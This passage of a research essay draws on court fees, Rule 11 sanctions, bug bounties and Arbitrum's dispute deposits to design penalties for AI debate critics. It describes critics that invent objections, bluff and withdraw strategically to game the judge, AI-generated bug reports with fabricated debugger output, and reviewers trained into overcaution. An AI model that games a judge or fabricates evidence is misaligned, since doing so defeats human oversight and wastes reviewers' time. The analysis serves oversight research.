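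England, where losers normally pay winners' costs, provides a test in the opposite direction. A reform capped the amount that winners could recover in the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, one of two places to bring intellectual property cases in England and Wales. Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation*, treat the cap as a halfway point between loser-pays and the American rule. They use differences between types of case to study the cap's effects, and their model covers the number of suits, settlements, the share of cases that plaintiffs win and how much plaintiffs spend.

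A second court improves on Florida's before-and-after comparison, since a change in the economy or in patent law should affect both courts. But plaintiffs can often choose between courts, so new cases in the capped court may have moved from the other one. Even with a good comparison, filings and win rates alone can't show whether the claims a cap attracts have merit. If filings rise and plaintiffs win a smaller share of cases, the extra claims may be weak, or they may be good claims by small firms with less money for lawyers.

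### More effort when more is at stake

Braeutigam and colleagues predicted that loser-pays rules would raise legal spending. The laboratory evidence is strong, but the evidence from courts is mixed. Snyder and Hughes estimated that Florida's rule raised the cost of defending a claim by $13,214 if it went to trial and by $7,632 if it settled, in 1980 dollars. Helland and Yoon could not confirm either increase. Fenn, Grembi and Rickman argue in *"No Win, No Fee", Cost-Shifting and the Costs of Civil Litigation* that cost-shifting helped drive up legal spending in the United Kingdom. "No win no fee" agreements, introduced there in 1995, created extra costs, which claimants could pass on to losing defendants from 2000 onward.

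In debate, the counterpart of legal spending is the effort that goes into persuasion, such as longer critiques, more emphatic wording or a search for arguments that the judge tends to believe. The contest in Coughlan and Plott's experiment gives a rough idea of how a fine would change this. Suppose a critic gains 1 if the judge upholds its objection, the proposer loses 1, and effort costs both of them something. Now the designer adds the fine of 0.67 from the earlier calculations:

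| Who receives the fine | Critic's effort | Proposer's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Up 56% | Down 6% |
| The proposer | Up 67% | Up 67% |

If nobody receives the fine, the critic has more at stake than the proposer and tries harder. When half of the outcome depends on effort, this raises the critic's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points, which slightly weakens the deterrent. Paying the fine to the proposer keeps the contest even but leads both sides to put in more effort. This is a reason to pay the proposer, though the proposer might then learn to invite baseless objections.

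Extra effort can help, since the critic may put some of it into checking the objection before raising it. The students couldn't check their claims this way, because their spending affected only the verdict, not the strength of the claim. The danger in debate is that the critic will instead use the effort to make a false objection more convincing.

A limit on the length of critiques discourages some kinds of persuasion without restricting the critic's private checking. But Kenton and colleagues enforced their limit by deducting points for every extra word, and a fine would make that deduction a weaker deterrent. The critic would lose the same number of points for an extra sentence, but the sentence might help it avoid a larger loss than before. A designer who adds a fine should therefore also raise the deduction or cut critiques off at a fixed length.

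## Whether court fees and sanctions deter sound claims

British employment tribunals provide better evidence than the studies of loser-pays rules, which couldn't show how many of the deterred claims were good ones. The tribunals hear workers' claims against employers, such as those for unpaid wages, unfair dismissal or discrimination. Claiming was free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees, partly to discourage weak claims. Four years later the Supreme Court struck down the fees, largely because of evidence that they had deterred people with genuine claims.

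### Tribunal fees from 2013 to 2017

The fee depended on the type of claim, not the amount at stake. A simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, cost £160 to file and £230 for a hearing, £390 in all. A more complex one, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination, cost £250 to file and £950 for a hearing, £1,200 in all. These figures come from *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court judgment that ended the fees. The government's lawyers could not explain to the court how ministers had chosen the amounts.

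Claims by individuals fell by 68%, from about 54,000 in the year before the fees to about 17,000 in the year to September 2015, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017). The ministry estimated that the improving economy alone would have reduced claims by about 8%. Adams and Prassl point out in *Vexatious Claims* that the government had predicted at least 31,863 individual claims a year with the fees in place, almost twice as many as the tribunals received in 2014/15.

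From spring 2014, workers also had to contact Acas, a free conciliation service, before they could claim. Conciliation must have settled some disputes that would otherwise have reached a tribunal, but it can't explain the collapse, because the number of cases had already fallen by 65% between the third and fourth quarters of 2013.

### Which claims disappeared

The share of claims that succeeded fell from 16% in June 2013 to 12% in January 2014, and had recovered only to 13% by September 2015. It should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. The Ministry of Justice concluded that the fees had not significantly changed outcomes, because the share of claims that failed was already rising before the fees began. Adams and Prassl report that the share of claims that tribunals struck out or dismissed rose from 15% to 25%. They also quote employment judges who thought that "determined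 but misguided claimants remain undeterred by fees".

Multiplying the ministry's figures gives about 8,600 successful individual claims a year before the fees and about 2,200 afterwards. In the Florida records, by contrast, the number of wins at trial stayed the same under loser-pays. The tribunal count is approximate because the percentages refer to complaints, and one claim can contain several. Acas probably settled some of the claims that would otherwise have succeeded. If it settled strong claims more often than weak ones, that could also explain why the success rate fell. Adams and Prassl warn that the figures can't establish how the fees affected the quality of claims.

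The size of the awards is better evidence, because only people who won received one. In 2012/13, awards were below £3,000 in 34% of successful race discrimination claims. By 2015/16 that share had fallen to 8%, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. Small awards also became rarer in unfair dismissal cases and in every other kind of discrimination case. Many people with small but sound claims had therefore stopped bringing them, unless small claims had suddenly become much easier to settle than large ones.

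From an Acas survey, the ministry estimated that between 3,000 and 8,000 people a year failed to settle their dispute and then didn't claim because, they said, they couldn't afford the fee. The ministry said they might only have meant that paying it would require cutting back on inessential spending, or might not have known that help was available. The government had expected 77% of claimants to qualify for a full or partial fee reduction, but the share who received one was still only about 29% in 2016. Claimants with £3,000 in savings didn't qualify, even if the money was a redundancy payment from the job in dispute.

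### Why a flat fee screens by size

A tribunal would normally order a losing employer to repay the claimant's fee, so in principle the fee was a charge for losing, much like the fine for a failed objection. But an official study found that only 49% of successful claimants received their full award, even after taking enforcement action, and 35% received nothing.

The table shows how likely a claimant must be to win before paying £390 is worthwhile on average. It excludes the claimant's time and any legal costs.

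| Amount claimed | Employers pay awards but never repay the fee | Employers always pay the award and the fee | Half of employers pay both and half pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | Never worthwhile | 57% | Never worthwhile |
| £500 | 78% | 44% | 88% |
| £5,000 | 8% | 7% | 14% |

If half of employers pay nothing when they lose, the fee deters a worker with a strong claim, such as an 80% chance of winning £500, but not one with a weaker claim for more money, such as a 20% chance of winning £5,000. A reliable refund would help, but the small claim would still need a much better chance of success than the large one to be worth bringing.

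Adams and Prassl made a similar calculation using survey data on real awards. They valued claimants' time at the minimum wage and generously assumed that tribunals would always order employers to repay the fee. Even so, about 35% of successful unfair dismissal claims and 51% of successful wage claims would not have been worth bringing, given the average chance of winning.

The fee also screened out claimants by income, since someone living from one payday to the next may be unable to pay £390 to bring even an excellent claim. The size of a claim and the claimant's bank balance are both weak evidence of whether the employer broke the law.

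An alternative is to link the fee to the amount claimed. The County Court did this for small claims, charging £50 online for a claim of up to £300 and £745 for one between £5,000 and £10,000. The ministry rejected the idea for tribunals because workers without lawyers find it hard to value a claim at the outset. Some claims, such as those for rest breaks, may not be about money.

### The UNISON judgment

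The trade union UNISON challenged the fees in court. It lost at first because the judges wanted proof that some workers were unable, rather than unwilling, to pay. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in its favour.

The court accepted that a government may charge fees and try to deter frivolous claims. But Parliament had not authorised ministers to prevent people from reaching a tribunal, so the fees were unlawful if they created a real risk of doing so, even without conclusive proof. The fall in claims was so sharp and lasting that the court concluded a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable. It did not think families should have to give up ordinary spending for months to enforce their rights. It added that even an affordable fee can prevent a claim by making it "futile or irrational" to pursue, as with many smaller claims.

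The government also had not shown that it needed fees this high. Lower fees might have raised as much money by attracting more claims, and there was no evidence that the existing fees had filtered out weak cases. The court also found that the fees were indirectly discriminatory, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals*.

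The judges also rejected the government's assumption that only the parties benefit from a claim. Employers respect workers' rights partly because any worker might enforce them. As an example of what can happen when that threat fades, Adams and Prassl cite a judge who reported that his law firm was telling employers they ran much less risk if they refused to pay or ignored former employees' wage claims. A proposer in training might likewise learn to make the kinds of error that critics no longer find worth raising.

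The government scrapped the fees immediately and had to refund those already paid, at a projected cost of more than £30 million. The University of Oxford's *A Journey to Justice* reports that claims more than doubled in the following year. This is strong evidence that the fees had deterred claims, though it doesn't show how many of the new claims were sound.

In 2024 the government proposed a much smaller fee. DLA Piper's *Consultation on proposal to reintroduce fees in the Employment Tribunals* describes a single payment of £55 for any type of claim, with no extra fee for a hearing. If half of employers pay nothing, a worker claiming £500 would then need a 20% chance of winning to break even, instead of 88%.

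### What a flat fee would do to a critic

An AI critic has no living expenses, so a flat fee would not deter poorer critics more than richer ones. It could still deter smaller objections more than larger ones if the critic's reward depends on how many votes it sways, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

A fee on objections can deter a sound objection but not an invented one. Suppose the fee is 0.2 and each of the judge's eight votes is worth 0.125. A critic that has found a small but real flaw expects to sway one vote, which is worth less than the fee, so it says nothing. A critic that invents a dramatic error has a 30% chance of swaying all eight votes, which is worth 0.3 on average, so it objects.

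A graded fee would work better here. If the fee were 35% of what the critic stood to gain, it would be 0.04 for the small objection, which would still be worth making, and 0.35 for the invented one, which would not. The critic would have to state in advance how serious the flaw was, and the designer would have to cap the critic's reward to match, to prevent it from understating the stakes. This raises the ministry's problem with valuing claims, because the critic may not know how the judge will react.

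A fine for failed objections avoids this if the judge rules separately on whether the stated flaw exists. A critic that points out a real but minor flaw is then not fined, even if the objection changes no votes. The judge will still reject some sound objections, and the fines for these can be large relative to the rewards if a typical successful objection earns little. A designer who wants to hear about small flaws should therefore scale the fine to the reward for a successful objection.

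### Mandatory sanctions under Rule 11

British tribunals already had a more selective deterrent, which was to order claimants to pay costs if they brought or conducted a case unreasonably. Adams and Prassl calculate that employers received such orders in only 0.4% of claims in 2012/13, and in fewer than 4% of those that failed at a hearing. The orders may have been rare because few claims were vexatious, or because judges were reluctant to penalize vexatious claims.

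A 1983 revision of Rule 11, the American federal rule on baseless court filings, required lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before filing. It also required judges to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation, instead of leaving the choice to them.

Kobayashi and Parker's *Civil Procedure* (1998) explains why a sanctions rule such as Rule 11 might be needed. A plaintiff can drop a suit without permission until the defendant formally responds to it. After that, the plaintiff needs the defendant's agreement or a court order, but few defendants would refuse to let a suit against them end. The plaintiff may have sued only because it was so easy to back out. Under Rule 11, a request for sanctions could continue after the suit had ended, and the prospect of an award gave the defendant a reason to pursue the request.

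That prospect also encouraged side disputes over whether a filing had been reasonable. Critics of the rule also feared for civil rights plaintiffs, who often need evidence that only the defendant has, or rely on untested legal arguments. A task force of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reported in 1989 that requests for sanctions succeeded far more often against civil rights plaintiffs than against others. A later study by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, found little sign of this disparity among plaintiffs with lawyers.

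Neither finding directly measures whether sound claims were deterred, because both concern people who did sue. A high rate of sanctions could reflect weaker filings or harsher judges. The tribunal data are more useful because they show small successful claims becoming rarer.

### The 21-day withdrawal period

A 1993 revision of Rule 11, the US federal rule on baseless court filings, let judges decide whether to impose sanctions and directed most financial penalties to the court instead of the opponent. It also gave anyone accused of a baseless filing 21 days to withdraw it without penalty. The changes were mainly meant to reduce side disputes over sanctions.

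Kobayashi and Parker argue that allowing withdrawal without penalty weakened the deterrent and might lead to more suits, more accusations under Rule 11 and higher total legal costs. A plaintiff can file first, see how the other side responds and drop the claim if it looks hopeless. They note that loser-pays rules have the same weakness if a plaintiff can quit before judgment, since almost all of them apply only after a court has ruled.

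Supporters of stricter sanctions add that the defendant has already paid a lawyer by the time the plaintiff withdraws. In 2013, 2015 and 2017, the House of Representatives passed bills to restore mandatory sanctions and abolish the 21-day period, but none became law. Opponents of the bills expected the side disputes to return and feared that civil rights plaintiffs would again bear the heaviest burden.

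In Federal Judicial Center surveys, most judges wanted to keep the 1983 rule in 1990, when it was in force, and most preferred the 1993 version in 2005, so both camps could cite judges in support. Judges may favour the rule they are used to. They also see only the cases that people file, so they can't easily tell whether a rule deters sound ones. Kobayashi and Parker note that the controversy exposed how little evidence there was about the effects of procedural rules in general. The argument that letting people withdraw claims without penalty encourages speculative suits is convincing in theory, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

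### Automatic or discretionary fines for critics

Judges had to impose the 1983 sanctions, but only after deciding that a filing was unreasonable, and the side disputes were about that decision. A debate designer could avoid these disputes by penalizing every objection that the judge rejects. This would also penalize honest mistakes, which is a serious problem in court, where a person bears the loss. For a critic in training, the main concern is whether the penalty makes it withhold sound objections.

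Letting the judge decide which failed objections to penalize would protect some honest critics. But both models would then learn to argue about what the critic could reasonably have believed, taking up attention the judge needs to evaluate the answer.

Discretionary fines may also be too rare to work. If a judge fined only 4% of failed objections, each fine would have to be 25 times as large to have the same average effect as an automatic fine, so a fine of 0.67 would become almost 17. Penalties of that size might well teach a critic never to object, as happened to some of the models in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments. A small automatic fine therefore seems better for a critic, though discretion may suit courts.

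### Letting a critic withdraw after a rebuttal

If a debate critic could withdraw an objection without penalty but was penalised for persisting, training would favour admitting mistakes that the proposer had pointed out. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study sometimes stood by such mistakes. Withdrawals would also leave the judge fewer objections to rule on, and the designer could delete the withdrawn ones before the judge read the debate.

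However, the same offer would protect a critic that bluffs. The judge in the earlier calculations upholds 30% of invented objections, so with a prize of 1 and a fine of 0.67, each one loses the critic 0.17 on average. But if the critic can withdraw without a fine after reading the proposer's rebuttal, and can tell from the rebuttal how the judge will rule, it will withdraw the 70% that would fail and win with the other 30%. Each invented objection then earns the critic 0.3 on average. A larger fine would not change this, because the critic never pays it.

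A real critic would predict the judge less accurately, so it would gain less. But training rewards it for predicting the judge better, and the proposer would still have to answer every bluff.

A smaller charge for withdrawing would preserve some of the benefit. With a charge of 0.45, an invented objection loses slightly more than it gains, even if the critic predicts the judge perfectly. An objection that the critic knows to be sound earns an average of 0.71, compared with 0.67 if the critic can't withdraw. With this judge, any charge below 0.43 would make bluffing profitable again.

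When the critic can withdraw an objection could matter more than how much withdrawing reduces the penalty. Under Rule 11, the 21 days for withdrawal begin only after the opponent has prepared and delivered a request for sanctions. A debate designer could instead let the critic withdraw without penalty before the proposer replies, and penalize withdrawals after that. The critic could then recheck its own work without penalty but could not use the rebuttal to find out which bluffs were likely to succeed. It would still be penalized for an honest mistake that only the rebuttal revealed, though less than if it had persisted.

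## False alarms in code review and bug bounties

Software developers receive warnings about their code from automated reviewers and from outsiders who look for security flaws. They can ignore these warnings, whereas a court has to rule on every claim that a plaintiff pursues to judgment. If too many warnings are wrong, developers may stop reading them and miss the correct ones.

### A reviewer that raises fewer objections

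Trębacz and colleagues tuned OpenAI's code reviewer to raise fewer but more reliable objections, even though this makes it miss some bugs. The reviewer reads a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, and comments on any bugs it finds. The team expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy tool, however good its best comments were. They also judged that even a correct comment may not be worth the effort of checking, for example if it points out a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

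Developers can instruct the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, or as many problems as possible. The longer list contains more real bugs and more false alarms. But when a model was allowed to read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. A debate designer could likewise try giving the critic better ways to check its objections before trying to make it more reluctant to object.

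By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. Neither figure measures accuracy, because developers may follow a mistaken comment or put off fixing a real bug, and pleased developers may react more often than annoyed ones. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to grade comments, but they found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalled being sure a comment was wrong and discovering after an hour's work that it was right.

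The team reverses its priorities for the automated checks that reward a code-writing model in training, putting catching mistakes ahead of avoiding false alarms because no developer has to read the results. This supports Brown-Cohen and Kenton's view that a critic's false objections can be tolerable in training. However, these checks can use extra information about the task that a debate judge may not have. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such checks may become overcautious.

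### Why people stop checking

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and each real bug caught early saves an hour. Checking comments then saves time overall if more than one in six is right. A cautious reviewer writes 10 comments, of which 7 are right, so checking them all takes 100 minutes and saves 420. A less cautious reviewer writes 100 comments, of which 15 are right. That is more than twice as many bugs, but checking all the comments takes 1,000 minutes and saves only 900. The developer is better off ignoring all 100 comments, and so catches none of the bugs, compared with 7 from the cautious reviewer.

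This argument is convincing, but there is little evidence for it. Trębacz and colleagues assert that people bypass noisy tools, but they don't report an experiment that varied the number of false alarms and measured how often developers ignored true alarms.

They also describe the opposite problem, in which some developers have begun to treat a review without objections as proof that the code is safe. Elasky and colleagues' judges similarly checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Tuning a reviewer to stay silent when it is unsure makes this mistake more dangerous, because it will leave more bugs unreported.

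### AI review of Linux patches

Linux developers argued about false alarms in 2026 after the release of Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel. According to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*, Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. Other maintainers, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes, objected.

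Morton and Stoakes disagreed partly about what to count. Morton estimated that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews identified a real bug, and Stoakes replied that the share of individual comments that were right must be lower. bexelbie (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, extracted 466 comments from 204 reviews of memory-management patches, or about 2.3 per review. If Morton's estimate applies to these reviews, the share of comments that were right could be anywhere from 26% to 82%. It would be 26% if each review that identified a real bug had only one right comment, and 82% if all the comments in those reviews were right and every other review had a single wrong comment.

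Sashiko's documentation puts false positives below 20%, based on a limited manual check, and describes most of them as a grey area. That fits Morton's estimate only at the very top of the range, so the two figures probably reflect different standards.

bexelbie also found that about one review in five mentioned bugs that were already in the surrounding code. These comments made up an average of 28% of such reviews. A penalty for unfounded objections would not discourage them, because the bugs may be real, but the author still has to deal with someone else's mistake. Repetition was not the problem, since only one pair of comments was nearly identical. The analysis sorted comments by subject and did not check whether they were correct.

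Developers disagree about whether Sashiko raises too many false alarms. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, a maintainer wanted fewer false positives before Sashiko's reviews went out by email, but was already reading them on its website. Another, in *Stop false review statements*, complained of many false positives and misleading comments. In *Everyone insane or what?*, the kernel developer Paolo Bonzini, posting as pbonzini (2026), reported that most of the developers he had asked found the false positive rate acceptable. He pointed out that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but people call them questions. He thought the reviews were useful for people who write complex patches but not yet ready for maintainers.

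False alarms may also do more than waste time. A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, worried that a convincing false alarm could lead a developer to break working code. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, replied that Sashiko was rarely both confident and wrong. Neither offered data, but the worry also applies to debate, where a proposer can learn to abandon correct steps that critics attack successfully.

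### Real bugs with inflated labels

The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, published a more direct measurement. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for security flaws, sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Maintainers' verdict | Number | Share |
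|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last claim was backwards, and the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability that the claim described. The maintainers confirmed few vulnerabilities, partly because they had recently raised their standard for classifying a bug as one.

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 4 were false alarms if a report only has to identify a real problem, and 40 were if it has to identify a vulnerability. A debate designer who penalizes failed objections must also choose what counts as a failure. Penalizing every report that is wrong in any respect would punish 36 reports of real bugs, and could teach a critic to stop mentioning them. If the penalty ignored whether a bug was mislabeled as a vulnerability, the critic would have no reason to avoid exaggeration. It would be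 better for the judge to rule separately on whether the flaw exists and how serious it is, with a small deduction for overstating its severity.

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem. Money alone can't explain why researchers exaggerate, since curl no longer pays for reports.

### curl's invented reports

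Until early 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders $500 for reporting a minor security flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, about how AI-written reports overwhelmed the programme. Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

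In May 2025, someone claimed to have found a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a demonstration and debugger output, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg regretted spending far too much time on it. Fake debugger output takes more work to expose than the quotations that critics invented in Kenton and colleagues' study.

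The curl team tried several remedies before it ended the bounty:

- It made reporters declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.
- It banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day.
- It shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat but not enough.

curl stopped paying bug bounties on 1 February 2026 and briefly left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports. Three days later, Stenberg remarked that ending the bounty might not make much difference. The project returned to HackerOne in March but did not resume payments. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April invented reports were no longer a problem and maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

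If those figures are roughly right, curl was receiving six to nine times as many valid reports as it would have at 2025's pace and the lowest success rate. Better models could explain both the larger number of reports and their higher quality, so it would be a mistake to credit the end of the bounty. Developers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and HackerOne dates its own surge in AI-assisted reports to February 2026, when more advanced models came out.

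### Accurate reports can overwhelm people too

Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. In June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports during July. Stenberg (2026) notes in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that about ten reports arrived each day during one week in October. curl then moved reports of less serious flaws to a public website so that more people could help assess them.

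By then almost none of the reports were invented. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes them as typically accurate but far too long, and rejects the suggestion that curl should ignore reports written with AI, because some describe real vulnerabilities. A flood of false alarms therefore does not always teach people to ignore everything. The maintainers had good reasons to keep reading, including contracts to supply customers with secure software, while most developers who receive automated comments have less at stake.

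An accurate report can take longer to handle than an invented one, because someone has to work out how serious the problem is and fix it. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security about a large business application. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, or about $36 per finding. The half hour is an assumption, and a security company has an interest in making the problem look large, but checking would still cost far more than scanning even at two minutes per finding.

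A penalty for false objections does not reduce this kind of overload. If a debate judge has limited time, the designer may also need to limit how much critics write or require them to put their most serious objection first.

### Removing a reward is different from imposing a cost

Ending a bounty removes the reward for a successful report but adds no penalty for a failed one. If a successful report used to earn $500 and a failed one nothing, both now earn nothing, so someone who reports only for money has no more reason to send a sound report than an invented one. Keeping the bounty but fining failed reports makes guessing unprofitable, while an expert who is usually right still profits.

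Human reporters have motives besides money, such as reputation and professional pride, which may be why curl kept receiving good reports after it stopped paying for them. An AI critic in training has only its reward, so it would not learn to look for errors if successful objections earned it nothing. Debate designers therefore shouldn't copy curl by removing that reward.

According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, stopped paying bounties because an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paused. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. The effects of losing the bounty are hard to isolate because Node.js had also begun to restrict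 who could report. Otherwise, this could have been a useful test of removing a reward, since Node.js did not choose the timing.

### Reputation scores and bans

Node.js requires researchers who report vulnerabilities through HackerOne to have a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's reputation score based on past reports (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since 19 February, newcomers without a score have had to contact the security team on Slack instead. The rule blocks careless repeat reporters, but it also makes it harder for a newcomer to report a serious flaw.

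Sherlock, a platform where outsiders compete to find flaws in blockchain programs, used to fine people for invalid reports. According to Sherlock's *Meeting the Payout Criteria*, the platform now withholds all of a reporter's earnings until they have submitted at least two valid reports and at least 20% of their reports are valid. It then pays them the full amount.

A reporter can therefore submit four invalid reports for each valid one. A fine equal to a quarter of the reward would also break even at one success in five, but the two rules affect the next report differently. Under Sherlock's rule, someone with 10 valid and 10 invalid reports can submit 30 hopeless ones without losing any pay. Someone with exactly 20% valid reports can lose access to all their earnings by submitting one more invalid report, even if it had a good chance of being valid. A fine would be the same for both reporters,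 so it better discourages a particular bad objection. Under Sherlock's rule, however, a reliable reporter loses no pay for an occasional honest mistake.

Immunefi, which hosts bounties for blockchain projects, can also suspend or ban reporters for spam or for misrepresenting how serious a flaw is, and can withhold their payments. To manage the growing number of reports, HackerOne now requires reporters to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*). Identity checks might also help with the problem at curl, where banned people could open new accounts.

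A debate designer could keep a similar record for a critic and have the judge give its objections less weight if they are often wrong. But training keeps changing the critic, so its record may describe habits it no longer has. A critic might also earn trust with easy objections and then use that trust to win with a false one.

### Fees and the size of the reward

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, charges a small, nonrefundable fee for every report, even valid ones. It also requires a working demonstration of the flaw. Demonstrations used to take a lot of effort, which discouraged guesses, but Stenberg notes that an AI can now produce one from a prompt or two. A demonstration is still useful evidence if someone runs it.

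Other platforms require a deposit. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets it at 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency), which the platform keeps if the report is invalid. Under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, the platform refunds the deposit for honest mistakes and may keep it only for abuses such as spam or deliberately inflated severity.

In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen proposes a deposit of about $100, with generous refunds for anyone who was at all earnest. If that caused too many arguments about who was earnest, he would charge a fee instead. He also warns that swindlers could set up fake bounties to collect the money.

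The table shows the chance of success above which a report is worth sending, ignoring the reporter's time.

| Charge | Reward of $500 | Reward of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $25, kept only if the report fails | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| $100, kept only if the report fails | 17% | 1% |
| $100, never refunded | 20% | 1% |

As with tribunal fees, a fixed charge discourages small claims much more than large ones. In the years before AI, about one in six reports to curl was valid. A non-refundable fee of $100 would have deterred a typical report of a minor flaw in those years, but not a report with a 2% chance of earning the top reward. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 and paying $20 for a valid report, so a reporter would need a 50% chance of success to break even. The size of the charge relative to the reward therefore matters far more than its dollar amount.

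### Reports that nobody sends

None of these organisations reports how many valid warnings its rules have prevented. HackerOne is best placed to measure some of them. Lee reports that HackerOne's AI agents now handle close to half of all reports, including duplicates, spam and other simple cases, and are at least as accurate on these as human analysts. If a reporter comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews the case. HackerOne could publish how often these reviews reverse the agents' decisions, although that figure would miss reporters who gave up and people who never submitted anything because of the identity check.

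curl's growing number of valid reports doesn't settle the question either. Better AI tools could have brought in many new reporters while the end of the payments drove away some of the old ones. The project's records would show only the combined result.

A lost report may also do less harm in software than in debate, because someone else can find the same flaw. The curl project often receives duplicate reports, and Stenberg thinks others would probably have reported the scanner's findings if Anthropic had not. An AI debate usually has only one critic, so nobody else raises an objection that it withholds. Besides planting known flaws, a designer could estimate this loss by having two critics examine the same answers, one trained with a penalty and one without. The designer would then check the reports carefully and count the real flaws that only the critic without the penalty reported, which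 would roughly measure how much the penalty had suppressed.

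## Deposits and limited numbers of challenges

Some bug bounty platforms keep a $25 deposit if a report turns out to be wrong. Arbitrum, a blockchain system, requires a deposit worth roughly $9 million from anyone who disputes a posted result. The deposit can be this large because a computer settles each dispute exactly and with little computation, so a challenger who has done the calculation correctly should not lose. Sports leagues use a milder deterrent by letting a team challenge the officials until it has been wrong a set number of times.

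### How a dispute works in BoLD

Using the Ethereum blockchain directly is expensive, so Arbitrum One processes transactions elsewhere and posts the results on Ethereum. Systems like this are known as optimistic rollups, because a posted result becomes final unless someone disputes it. A false result could let an attacker steal everything users have deposited, which *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts at around $10 billion. Since February 2025, a protocol called BoLD has settled the disputes. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes the steps:

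1. Someone posts a result with a deposit of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency. If nobody posts a different result within about a week, it becomes final.
2. Anyone who calculated a different result can post it, with a deposit of the same size.
3. Both sides have committed to every intermediate state of the calculation. They repeatedly halve the stretch on which they disagree, first to find the disputed block of transactions, then a range of about 8 million instructions within it, and finally a single instruction. The last two stages require further deposits of 555 and 79 ETH.
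4. A program on Ethereum executes that one instruction.
5. The side with the correct result gets its deposits back, and the other side loses everything it put up.

The two sides could disagree at any of up to 2^69 points, but an honest party needs to send only about 60 transactions. Doubly-efficient debate also ends by checking one disputed step. However, people judge that step, whereas an instruction has only one correct outcome.

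To dispute a result in BoLD, a challenger has to post a complete alternative, and comparing the two shows exactly where the error is. An honest challenger therefore never has to guess where the flaw is, unlike a critic facing an obfuscated argument.

### How Arbitrum chose the deposits

Even a hopeless dispute holds up all withdrawals for about a week, and the largest deposit is meant to make causing that delay expensive. In October 2024, Arbitrum valued the assets that users might want to withdraw at $3.4 billion. At 5% interest a year, a week's delay would cost their owners about $3.27 million. The deposit was then worth about $9.2 million, nearly three times as much. But a fixed deposit can become too small as the system grows. If the assets were worth $10 billion, the delay would cost $9.6 million, slightly more than the deposit.

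The two smaller deposits protect against floods of false claims. For each false result an attacker posts, the defenders may have to put up 555 ETH at the next stage, where the attacker can put up nothing. Each deposit is therefore six and a half to seven times the next smaller one. Ten false results would cost an attacker 36,000 ETH, while the defenders would need about 5,550 ETH plus transaction fees. The defenders would get their deposits back. Arbitrum estimates that an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders need. In debate, by contrast, a false objection usually takes less effort to make than to answer.

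A higher ratio would also require larger deposits from honest parties. Arbitrum calculates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion. An earlier version aimed for a ratio of 10 and needed 1,110 ETH in challenge deposits. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, reports that removing one stage and recalculating the amounts reduced those deposits to 634 ETH.

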